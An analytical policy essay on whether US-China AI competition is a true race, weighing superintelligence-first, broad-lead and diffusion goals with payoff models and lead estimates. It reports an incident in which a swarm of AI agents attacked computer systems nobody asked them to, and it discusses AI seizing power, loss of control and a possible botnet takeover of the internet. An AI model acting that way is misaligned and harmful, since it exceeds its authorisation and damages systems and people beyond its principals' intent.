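Real side effects could easily be larger. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that the goals of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and sustaining innovation conflict with one another. Waller openly accepts one side effect, the loss of safeguards. He describes careful reflection, government restraints and the licensing of AI developers as normal ways to limit the dangers of a technology that can easily get out of control, and says the country must now do without them. Targeted efforts have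 side effects too. A concentrated military programme, for example, might alarm Beijing more than general investment would.

### Rivalry as a source of money

Edelman says the United States "does very, very well when there is a competitive factor involved", as it did against the Soviet Union and does now with China. This observation applies whether or not anyone knows what the lead is for. But he rejects the race as a description of AI, and thinks that in America it is mostly a way to rationalise policies after the fact.

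Schumer used the rivalry with China to argue for public funding. In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, from 2023, he said that China had not waited to invest in science and chips, and that America had "met them, maybe even exceeded them" with the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded both. He wanted the same for AI, and in May 2024 he and three other senators, two of them Republicans, proposed $32 billion in emergency funding to secure "America's dominance in AI", according to the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*.

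Fear of China evidently helped to pass one large law, but since then it has more often led to promises than to funding. In the 2023 remarks Schumer also complained that Congress had never funded many things the act authorised. Eight months after the $32 billion proposal, in his speech on DeepSeek, he again asked colleagues to make "the investments necessary for the U.S. to win". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, told the 2025 hearing that seven bills the committee had passed the year before had stalled.

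Most of the money for American AI now comes from companies. Kyle Chan, who appeared with Edelman on the Brookings podcast, cited estimates that American spending on data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. He attributed this to AI companies racing one another to AGI. Edelman thought that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon probably had more spare cash than the Chinese government could marshal. The American industry therefore hardly depends on appeals to national rivalry, though they could still matter for things companies tend not to pay for, such as basic science.

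Rivalry can mobilise the other side too. Edelman asks whether American restrictions and statements gave Chinese nationalists the political support they needed to attempt an entirely domestic chip industry, and concedes that "we may never know". China's effort is broad. Williams describes how Moutai, a state-owned company known for its liquor, set up funds for semiconductors and biotechnology, and how the government began a $47.5 billion third round of its national chip fund. The desire to catch up had raised billions, but it did not help officials tell good projects from bad ones. Williams reports that corruption marred the fund's first round and that a chip plant in Wuhan failed to produce a single chip.

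### Keeping the goal vague

Politicians who disagree about what AI is for can still vote together for policies to help their country lead in it. At the 2025 hearing, Cantwell said, "I am all for winning." She and Cruz had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt a rule restricting AI chip exports, which they might never have done if they had first had to agree on a purpose for American AI.

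Cantwell and Cruz disagreed about much else. Cantwell wanted continued funding for the National Science Foundation and a bill on AI standards. Cruz mocked the idea of government "guidance documents" for AI engineers as "seemingly something out of Orwell". Both thought their approach would help America win, so the shared goal could not settle the argument. Kahl told Chivvis that Washington's consensus on competing with China was "maybe too much of one". A coalition can stay united around a vague goal while its members give speeches or oppose a particular rule, but they have to settle their differences when they write a budget or a law.

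Members of such a coalition may also not want every kind of AI. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), Vance has become hesitant about some uses of AI and about treating it as a person. He evidently would rather not lead in some of the countless applications he spoke of in Paris.

A government might also be vague to hide its priorities. If Beijing knew which capability Washington valued most, it could direct its spies and its own research toward it. This is a fair reason not to publish a goal, though the officials who divide up the money would still need to know it. Secrecy also has limits because the United States publishes its export rules and much of its budget. A Chinese analyst can learn a good deal about American priorities from which chips the United States refuses to sell.

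### A broad lead as a means

The argument holds up only for governments that can list the outcomes they want but don't know which will matter most. For them, a broad lead can be a reasonable means. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, describes roughly this problem in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*. He sets out several possible futures, beginning with one in which superintelligence is close and the first country to reach it would "take a heck of a lot". A government unsure which future it faces can look for measures that would help in most of them.

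Attracting and training researchers is probably the best example. Williams wants to keep drawing scientists from abroad and to spend more on education at home, and talent is the first reason Edelman gives for betting on American innovation. Researchers can often move between problems when priorities change, so a government can pay for their training before it knows which problem will be most urgent. Additional electricity can also be redirected as priorities change.

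Officials will be confident enough about some outcomes to target them directly. Chan thinks that calling the rivalry a race oversimplifies it, but he still wants the United States to keep a lead in "some narrow areas" such as cyber capabilities. He fears that China could otherwise test a more powerful model against American defences first. Because he gives that reason, officials also know to check whether those defences would hold.

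Waller's demand that America always dominate is harder to defend because he gives no outcomes for judging whether the lead is large enough, or whether some part of it is no longer worth the cost. Williams, who also wants the country to move faster, acknowledges that money is limited and that presidents, agencies and Congress will have to allocate it "wisely". To do that, they will need to know what the spending is meant to achieve.

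## Being first to superintelligence as the outcome

Of the outcomes people propose for AI policy, only being first to superintelligence would make the competition a true race. If the first country to build superintelligence could use it to overpower every other country, even a close second would gain little. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the stakes in much this way in September 2026, saying that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

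A lead of that kind is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 must be enough "to achieve complete world domination". A country that could win any conventional war, or whose economy grew twice as fast as everyone else's, would not have such an advantage if a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Advocates often name a nearer goal than superintelligence, such as AGI. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners who wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Officials could test a model against that definition. But the case for racing depends on using such a system to dominate rivals, which owning it does not guarantee.

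### From better research to domination

The path to superintelligence begins with AI that improves AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. For progress to keep speeding up, AI has to add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. It must also speed up every part of research. If experiments need scarce chips, a model that generates ideas for a hundred experiments a day won't make them run any faster than the available chips allow.

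Next, the leader's advantage has to grow. Faster progress may not put the follower further behind in time, but it can still widen the gap in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and their AI's capability on some measure doubles every year. The leader's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months and stays there for half a year, the same six-month lead is worth three doublings, making the leader's AI eight times as capable. The gap stays that wide only while progress stays that fast and the follower cannot skip part of the path by copying or stealing.

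The leader then has to turn better AI into power over other countries. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI lets its owner dominate any rival one level behind. There may be no such level, and a country might need to reach level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. Military strength also depends on building large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Undermining a rival's nuclear deterrent would probably take a very large lead, gained quickly.

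Finally, the leader must be able to control its own AI, and its government must be willing to use the advantage. Gwern pressed advocates of racing on the second point. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about one in four.

### Amodei's case and Bauschard's questions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is an unusual advocate of being first, because he also wants American companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers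 share models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making AI act as its makers intend, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

Unless China slows down too, he would have companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. He says a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" because Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and because if China avoided those risks, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He also wants to lengthen the democracies' lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs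 of American models. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legal limits on self-improvement in November, he still held that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

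Amodei, then, values a lead partly because it gives time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "every month of lead" would matter for safety and that a close race would be the most dangerous kind. Anthropic has likewise contrasted a commanding democratic lead in 2028 with a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". People can check whether a lead serves this purpose by looking at whether companies slowed down and what safety work they did. But a country that uses its whole lead this way will lose it unless something also slows its rival, so Amodei's plan depends heavily on the restrictions working.

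Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, replied the next day in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs competitive cyber defences and drones. But he objects that Amodei never shows how a Chinese lead would produce Chinese domination. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military control when somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and organise the troops. He would be persuaded, for example, by an argument that China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through cyberspace and that American systems could not detect the attacks, block them or recover. He would consider that a serious advantage whatever the general rankings showed.

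Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey China. This is only partly fair, because Amodei considers both the possibility that China loses control of its AI and the possibility that it doesn't, and finds both dangerous. But Bauschard rightly asks for some idea of how likely each is, which Amodei's argument needs. If Chinese developers would probably lose control, export controls would be worth having as a safety measure, and the prospect of Chinese domination would matter much less.

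Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. China's public reaction to the essay was milder. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). President Trump also attacked it, calling efforts to slow American AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Chinese experts told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic would gain from curbs on its Chinese competitors, so there is good reason to look for evidence from people who would not.

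### Four assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine whether racing serves a country's own interests. A moral case for racing would also have to show that the country's victory would be much better for the world. They identify four assumptions behind the self-interested case: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls it before their rivals gains a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage, and some rival is already racing or probably will.

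They begin by granting all four, but still find racing a poor choice because it raises the risk of catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. AI that pursues its own goals could seize power. People who control an obedient AGI could use it for terrible ends. A rival might start a war to prevent its own subjugation. Rapid change could overwhelm one institution after another until society collapsed, or people could gradually hand over decisions until they no longer governed themselves. Making AI obedient addresses only the first of these five dangers. It might even make a preventive war more likely, since the owner of an obedient AGI could use it with confidence.

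Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development would also slow their work. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about today's would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and do less safety work at every level of capability. They also point out that a test for dangerous behaviour is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping when a model fails it. Both sides can be right, since researchers need capable models and enough time to study them.

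The second assumption is the one they doubt most directly, for the reasons given above about levels of capability and weapons. They leave the first and third standing. On the fourth, they question whether other countries are racing to AGI at all, and argue that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rivals race. They set out the choice as a table of payoffs for one country, with higher numbers better:

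| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2, or 1 after counting the added risks |

Whether the payoff when both countries race is 2 or 1, each does better by racing whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields 2 or 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Counting the added risks makes the result worse but doesn't change the incentive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race.

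Their case for holding back therefore depends on influence over the rival. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but treating them as real quantities shows how much influence it would take. Suppose the chance that the rival races is *s* if the country holds back and *t* if the country races. Using the lower number, holding back is worth 3 − 3*s* on average and racing is worth 4 − 3*t*. Holding back is therefore better if *t* − *s* is more than one third, meaning that the country's own racing would raise the chance of the rival racing by more than about 33 percentage points.

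Agreements could also lower *s*, though negotiators would have to start small. In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) observes that the two governments do not yet agree on which AI risks are most serious, but thinks they can cooperate without trusting each other.

### When racing pays

The disputed quantities fit into one inequality. Racing pays only if

*qB* > *rC*

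where *q* is how much racing adds to a country's chance of being first, *B* is the gain from being first and not second, *r* is how much racing adds to the chance of a catastrophe that both sides would share, and *C* is the cost of that catastrophe. Because *q* counts only what racing adds, it can be small for a country that would probably come first anyway. *B* excludes the medicines and growth the country would get from AI even in second place.

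Suppose that racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of being first (*q* = 0.2) and that being first is worth 10 units (*B* = 10). Suppose also that racing adds 2 points to the chance of catastrophe (*r* = 0.02) and that a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units (*C* = 100). The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so racing breaks even. Now suppose the rival soon catches up, which halves the value of being first to 5. The expected gain falls to 1 while the expected loss is still 2. To break even again, racing would have to add 40 points to the chance of being first, or only 1 point to the chance of catastrophe.

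These numbers are invented, and a supporter of racing could reasonably choose others. Someone who thinks permanent domination by a rival would be as bad as the catastrophe would set *B* equal to *C*, which makes racing worthwhile whenever *q* is larger than *r*. With the figures above, the expected benefit of racing would then be ten times the expected harm. Anyone who takes Bessent's remark literally holds roughly this position, and it is consistent if a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

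Others dispute *q*. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that those who expect China to win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to American fears in the late 1950s of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set American AI back by perhaps 1% or 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. If so, a government can lower *r* through ordinary safety rules while barely reducing its chance of being first.

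*r* also rises with *B*, because the more the winner stands to gain, the more the loser has to fear and the more reason it has to sabotage the winner's data centres or fire missiles at them. An advocate who argues for a very large *B* should expect a larger *r*, or explain why the losing side would not attack.

### How long leads last

The value of being first depends heavily on how soon others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber security.

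These figures do not measure the gap between China and the United States. Raschka found the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, so part of the gap he measured is between open-weight and closed models. Public scores also exclude models that American and Chinese developers have not released. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models were behind America's "by several months or more", and in November Dan Wang estimated the national gap at six to nine months.

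A lead of six to nine months is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. He also says companies should slow by no more than their lead, so they wouldn't have enough time unless export controls widened the gap or China agreed to slow down too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the shortfall is much larger, because making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

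Followers have caught up quickly before. In the best-known case, DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1, though that was nearly two years ago and involved a single method. One way to catch up is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. China's commerce ministry called American accusations of large-scale distillation groundless, according to Global Times. Anthropic's figures suggest a determined effort to learn from Claude, but they do not measure how many months of work it saved.

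Spies could steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a company at the top level could withstand a well-funded state's most serious operations. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reached a similar judgement about American developers, and warned that a national project built from existing parts might install Chinese components designed for spying or sabotage. A stolen model is still of limited use to a country without the chips and expertise to run and improve it.

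If followers rely on learning from American models, slowing the leaders may slow the followers too. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that American companies could then advance more slowly and keep their lead. Its author calls this speculation, and the argument would not apply to Chinese research that doesn't depend on American work.

Leads in hardware have lasted much longer. Arbel and Tokson mention chip-printing machines, and the Dutch company ASML has for years been the only maker of the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. A podcast speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* said in 2024 that people in China's chip industry expected to go without such a machine for "some number of years", though they were "not really worried".

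Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, also considers America's lead in computing power safer than its lead in research. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China and treats this as a lead of several years. The research lead is only a few months, and Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" as long as China can distil or steal American models. A leading American developer with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. The United States could therefore devote some of its chips to safety and security and still match China's speed.

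### Whether self-improvement widens the gap

An advantage in computing power would matter more if AI did most of the research, since more chips could then run more artificial researchers. Some evidence suggests that AI is doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

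That is a fast rise, but the share of work AI leads differs from the speed it adds. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74% as long, so research would be about 35% faster. If the share reached 90%, research would be ten times as fast. The last tasks that need people therefore have a large effect on speed. This estimate is crude, because Claude may also speed up the people and may do work that nobody would have done otherwise.

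Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is contributing to its own AI progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed an unusually good model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely and not have meant that progress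 was accelerating. The October account deserves more weight on the question of speed because it rests on measurements.

Many people inside the companies expect automated AI research to have a large effect. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

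Even if AI is making research faster, the public evidence does not so far show that it is widening leads. Chinese developers use AI in their research too, and can learn from whatever American companies release. In 2025 Colin Kahl thought Chinese models were perhaps six months behind, and a year later Wang put the gap at six to nine months. These estimates are too rough to show a trend, and half a year is a short time to see the effect of an acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer.

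### What would settle it

If self-improvement creates runaway leads, the gap should grow in months as well as in performance as AI's share of research climbs. Companies with more chips should also pull away from companies with fewer, inside the United States as well as between countries. If Claude's share rose from 26% to 80% and the best Chinese models were still six to nine months behind, the case for a true race would be much weaker. A fair comparison would need to include unreleased models. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could provide some of the American data. Chinese data would be harder to get, although IFP wants the two governments to start preparing ways to verify each other's claims.

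Armed forces can test whether a lead would bring domination by running exercises in which attackers use the newest models and defenders try to protect a power grid or hide a submarine with models from six months earlier. If the defenders usually succeed, a six-month lead is worth much less than Bessent implies. Companies can also hire skilled attackers to try to steal a model's parameters. As long as these attackers succeed, no government should count on keeping a lead.

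The risk of losing control is the hardest to test in advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can get decisive evidence on how difficult a sufficiently capable system is to control until one exists. Governments will have to estimate *r* before then, and an official who wants to race should be able to state the estimate the policy assumes.

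## Wide use of AI as the outcome

People who doubt that the first superintelligence will settle everything often propose wide use of AI as the outcome to aim for. They may mean that most of the world uses AI from their country, or that their own country's firms, hospitals and public offices use AI well, wherever it comes from. Culbreth (2026) observes in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that much of the American discussion of "diffusion" concerns the first meaning, such as whether allies adopt American chips and models.

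Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Qwen helps Airbnb serve its customers more cheaply, using it advances one goal, better use of AI by American firms, but harms the other, American developers' share of the market. An official told to promote "AI adoption" would not know whether to count this as a success.

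### Market share as the measure of winning

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, stated the first goal clearly in September 2025. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he said the race was about the whole AI stack, and about getting most of the world to use the American one for the sake of both the economy and national security. He said of winning that "the metric is market share." David Sacks, then Krishnan's boss, has given a narrower version in addition to the 80 percent threshold. Helen Toner described this version to 80,000 Hours as a goal of gaining a larger share of the chip market, by which America is winning as long as it sells chips to China.

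Krishnan's metric gives officials something to count, but it is unclear how far the White House has adopted it as its test of success. Exporting the full stack to allies is part of America's AI Action Plan, but Krishnan put forward the metric at a conference. Other senior officials have continued to talk about a lead. In June 2026 Brookings played clips of Scott Bessent saying "We want to make sure that we keep that lead" and of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Neither mentioned market share in the clips. It is safer to treat the metric as the view of two advisers in 2025 than as settled policy.

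Krishnan suggested measuring share by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, though Axios noted that this would be hard to do for Chinese AI. An official could also count chips, downloads or revenue, and might find a different leader with each measure.

Suppose 100 firms in a third country each process 10 million tokens a day. Forty of them pay an American company $5 per million tokens to use its closed model. The other 60 use a Chinese open-weight model. Fifty of those download it, run it on their own machines and pay nobody for it, while ten pay a Chinese company $0.50 per million tokens to run it. The models run on American chips for 85 of the 100 firms and on Chinese chips for the other 15.

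| What the official counts | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of models | 0% | 100% |
| All tokens | 40% | 60% |
| Tokens on the model companies' own servers | 80% | 20% |
| Spending on models | 98% | 2% |
| Tokens processed on each country's chips | 85% | 15% |

America reaches Sacks's 80% on three of these measures and falls far short on the other two. The third figure may be the most misleading, because AI companies can easily report the tokens processed on their servers, but nobody collects data on the tokens that other firms process on their own machines.

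The real market is split in a similar way. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers had built more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. American companies, however, were far ahead in revenue. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models and more than 180,000 models derived from them. Graylin also cites the April 2026 rankings from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in which four of the six most-used models were Chinese. The Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones.

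These counts are imperfect measures of use. One firm can download a model once and use it all year, while another firm's software downloads it every night. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from a developer. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, tracked visits to the websites of large language models from 135 countries between April 2024 and May 2025, which misses the use of models built into other software.

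Some products do not clearly belong to either the United States or China. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, said it had trained its own model, Composer 2, which turned out to be an adapted version of China's Kimi K2.5. A customer who pays Cursor increases both American revenue and the use of a Chinese model. If the model runs on Nvidia chips, as Graylin says most Chinese models are designed to do, the customer also increases demand for American hardware.

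Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, have gained share in their home market. Nvidia had at least 90% of AI chip sales in China before 2023, but Chinese chips made up 41% of the market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei.

### From market share to power

Krishnan wants market share for the sake of economic dominance and national security. The economic benefit is fairly easy to see if share means revenue, since American companies earn the money, but less obvious if it means downloads of free models. The security benefit is harder still to establish. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, did not see why it should matter to American security whether someone in Brazil or South Africa used ChatGPT or a Chinese model. He added that a cynic might suspect AI companies of promoting the idea because they wanted government help with sales.

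Toner thinks the best case for seeking wide use of American AI is soft power, the influence a country gains because others like or rely on what it offers. Toner compares AI to Hollywood films and American music, which are probably good for America even though it is "hard to put your finger on" why. If people around the world use American AI, the United States may find it easier to shape technical standards, build relationships and influence what people expect of the technology.

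The soft-power argument is plausible, but it does not justify everything its advocates sometimes ask for, such as helping other countries build world-class supercomputers. Toner points out that governments and large companies often want a finished product and help fitting it into their existing systems. They may need a few visiting engineers more than the most advanced model or hundreds of thousands of chips.

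Wiblin asked how America gains if a foreign user can download an American open-weight model, retrain it to express different values and run it locally. Toner replied that people who use open models tend to stay in contact with the developers and with one another, so some influence remains. In The Wire China, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke expect China to gain soft power and goodwill from its open models in the same way, although many of those models censor sensitive political topics. Neither argument includes a measurement of the influence gained.

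Market share can also give a country power to threaten foreign customers. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer, and its government can order it to, but a company that has released its model's parameters cannot take them back. The Chinese models that lead in downloads therefore give Beijing little of this power, though customers may worry about hidden security flaws. American companies have more of it. R. David Edelman told Brookings that the main conversation he heard at the Munich Security Conference was about European anxiety over depending on American technology that Washington might withhold.

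A country that uses its market share to threaten customers can therefore lose that share, because they are likely to look for other suppliers. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for years, but American restrictions on chips gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

Officials may also pursue the number instead of what it was meant to measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law. They could raise America's share of tokens by subsidising foreign firms to run American models on work that nobody needs. They could raise its share of chips by selling to Chinese developers who then take customers from American developers. Krishnan and Dario Amodei disagreed about this trade-off at the same Axios event.

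Officials can reduce this risk by checking directly whether they are getting the benefit they want. If they want allied hospitals and power companies to be safe from interference by Beijing, they can test the AI systems these organizations use for hidden flaws and ask who could switch them off. A Chinese open-weight model on a hospital's own computers might pass, while an American product running on badly secured servers might fail. If they want influence over technical standards, they can look at which proposals the standards bodies adopt.

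### Ding's case for use at home

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the best-known advocate of the second goal, using AI well at home. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. Many people in national security expect a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country introduces AGI. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon", and most of the paper is a national strategy for it. Ding told the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that this marathon has no obvious finish line and will last decades.

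Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through a whole economy, as electricity did. Such technologies raise productivity across many industries, but only after a long process of adoption. Electricity increased American productivity about four decades after the first dynamo, because people first had to develop complementary inventions such as steam turbines. In the long run, a country's military and diplomatic power depends on its economic growth. Ding concludes that a country's power depends more on how well it spreads a technology than on whether it invented it.

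Officials should therefore measure diffusion capacity, which is the ability to carry breakthroughs from places like Stanford, Tsinghua, OpenAI and DeepSeek to small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province. The usual indicators, such as research spending, the rankings of top universities and the number of leading AI start-ups, cover what Ding calls innovation capacity.

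How widely a country uses AI can matter more than how good the AI is. Suppose one country's AI raises the output of firms that use it by 6%, and those firms produce 20% of national output. The national gain is 1.2%. A second country has worse AI that raises output by 4%, but the firms using it produce half of national output, so the country gains 2%. To catch up, the first country could improve its AI until it raised those firms' output by 10%, or spread its existing AI until the firms using it produced a third of national output.

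In the example, every firm gains equally. In practice, the firms with the most to gain may adopt first, so each further round of adoption could be worth less. Gains from adoption are also a poor measure of dangers such as a cyberattack, where one very capable model might matter more than millions of ordinary users.

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. According to UBS, Britain's early lead in steam power eventually gave way to American and German dominance, and the United States later outpaced Japan in computing because it spread the technology more effectively. Ding also points out that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it more widely. These cases count against the assumption that the country that invents a technology keeps the benefits. They isolate the effect of diffusion less well, because the countries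 differed in many other ways, such as the Soviet Union's centrally planned economy.

History would also be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself quickly. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can accept Ding's account of electricity and still fear that a rival will win before small businesses have adopted AI. Ding's argument is strongest if useful AI continues to depend on training, equipment and changes in how people work.

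### Measures that would help, and what the data show

A government that accepted Ding's argument would have different priorities from one trying to reach AGI first. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding recommends that Washington train AI engineers at more institutions, support partnerships between government and business, and help smaller firms develop AI skills. Ding also wants Washington to focus more on "running fast" and less on restricting China's access to technology.

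Some of the institutions needed for wide use of AI already exist. Participants in a workshop for the National Science Foundation named small business development centres, libraries, community colleges and the Cooperative Extension System, which has long brought research to farmers. NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* adds that these networks lack the staff, training and steady funding to take on AI. The participants thought the best investment would be in the networks' staff, because each of them can help many users.

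CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* argues that American companies have built an enormous supply of AI, but the strategy will succeed only if the rest of the economy creates enough demand for it. Ding compares the White House plan's attention to slow adoption to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out", because he thinks the administration has done far more to damage America's long-term ability to spread AI than to improve it.

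Safety rules can also look different when the goal is wide use of AI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that a country needs public trust to deploy AI on a large scale. A rule that delays a model by a month might slow progress toward AGI but speed up adoption if it persuades hospitals that they can rely on the product. Officials can find out whether a particular rule does this by asking the hospitals.

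Experts disagree about which country is ahead. Ding (2023) told senators in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its capacity to spread technology. Ding takes a similar view in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, based on China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. The Stimson Center thinks China "may already be years ahead" in deployment, with AI in use in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

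Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since Ding gave that testimony before China's latest push for adoption. The two sides also look at different things, Ding at how well a country can spread a technology to ordinary firms and the Stimson Center at prominent uses that a determined government can arrange. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, but a robot that repeats one fixed movement does not necessarily use much AI.

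*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how firms in the United States use AI. Most of these firms (66%) use it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% report cutting jobs because of it. Workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it, so a count of adopting firms can overstate or understate actual use. Firms that use AI more broadly also perform better, perhaps because AI helps them or because well-run firms are quicker to try it.

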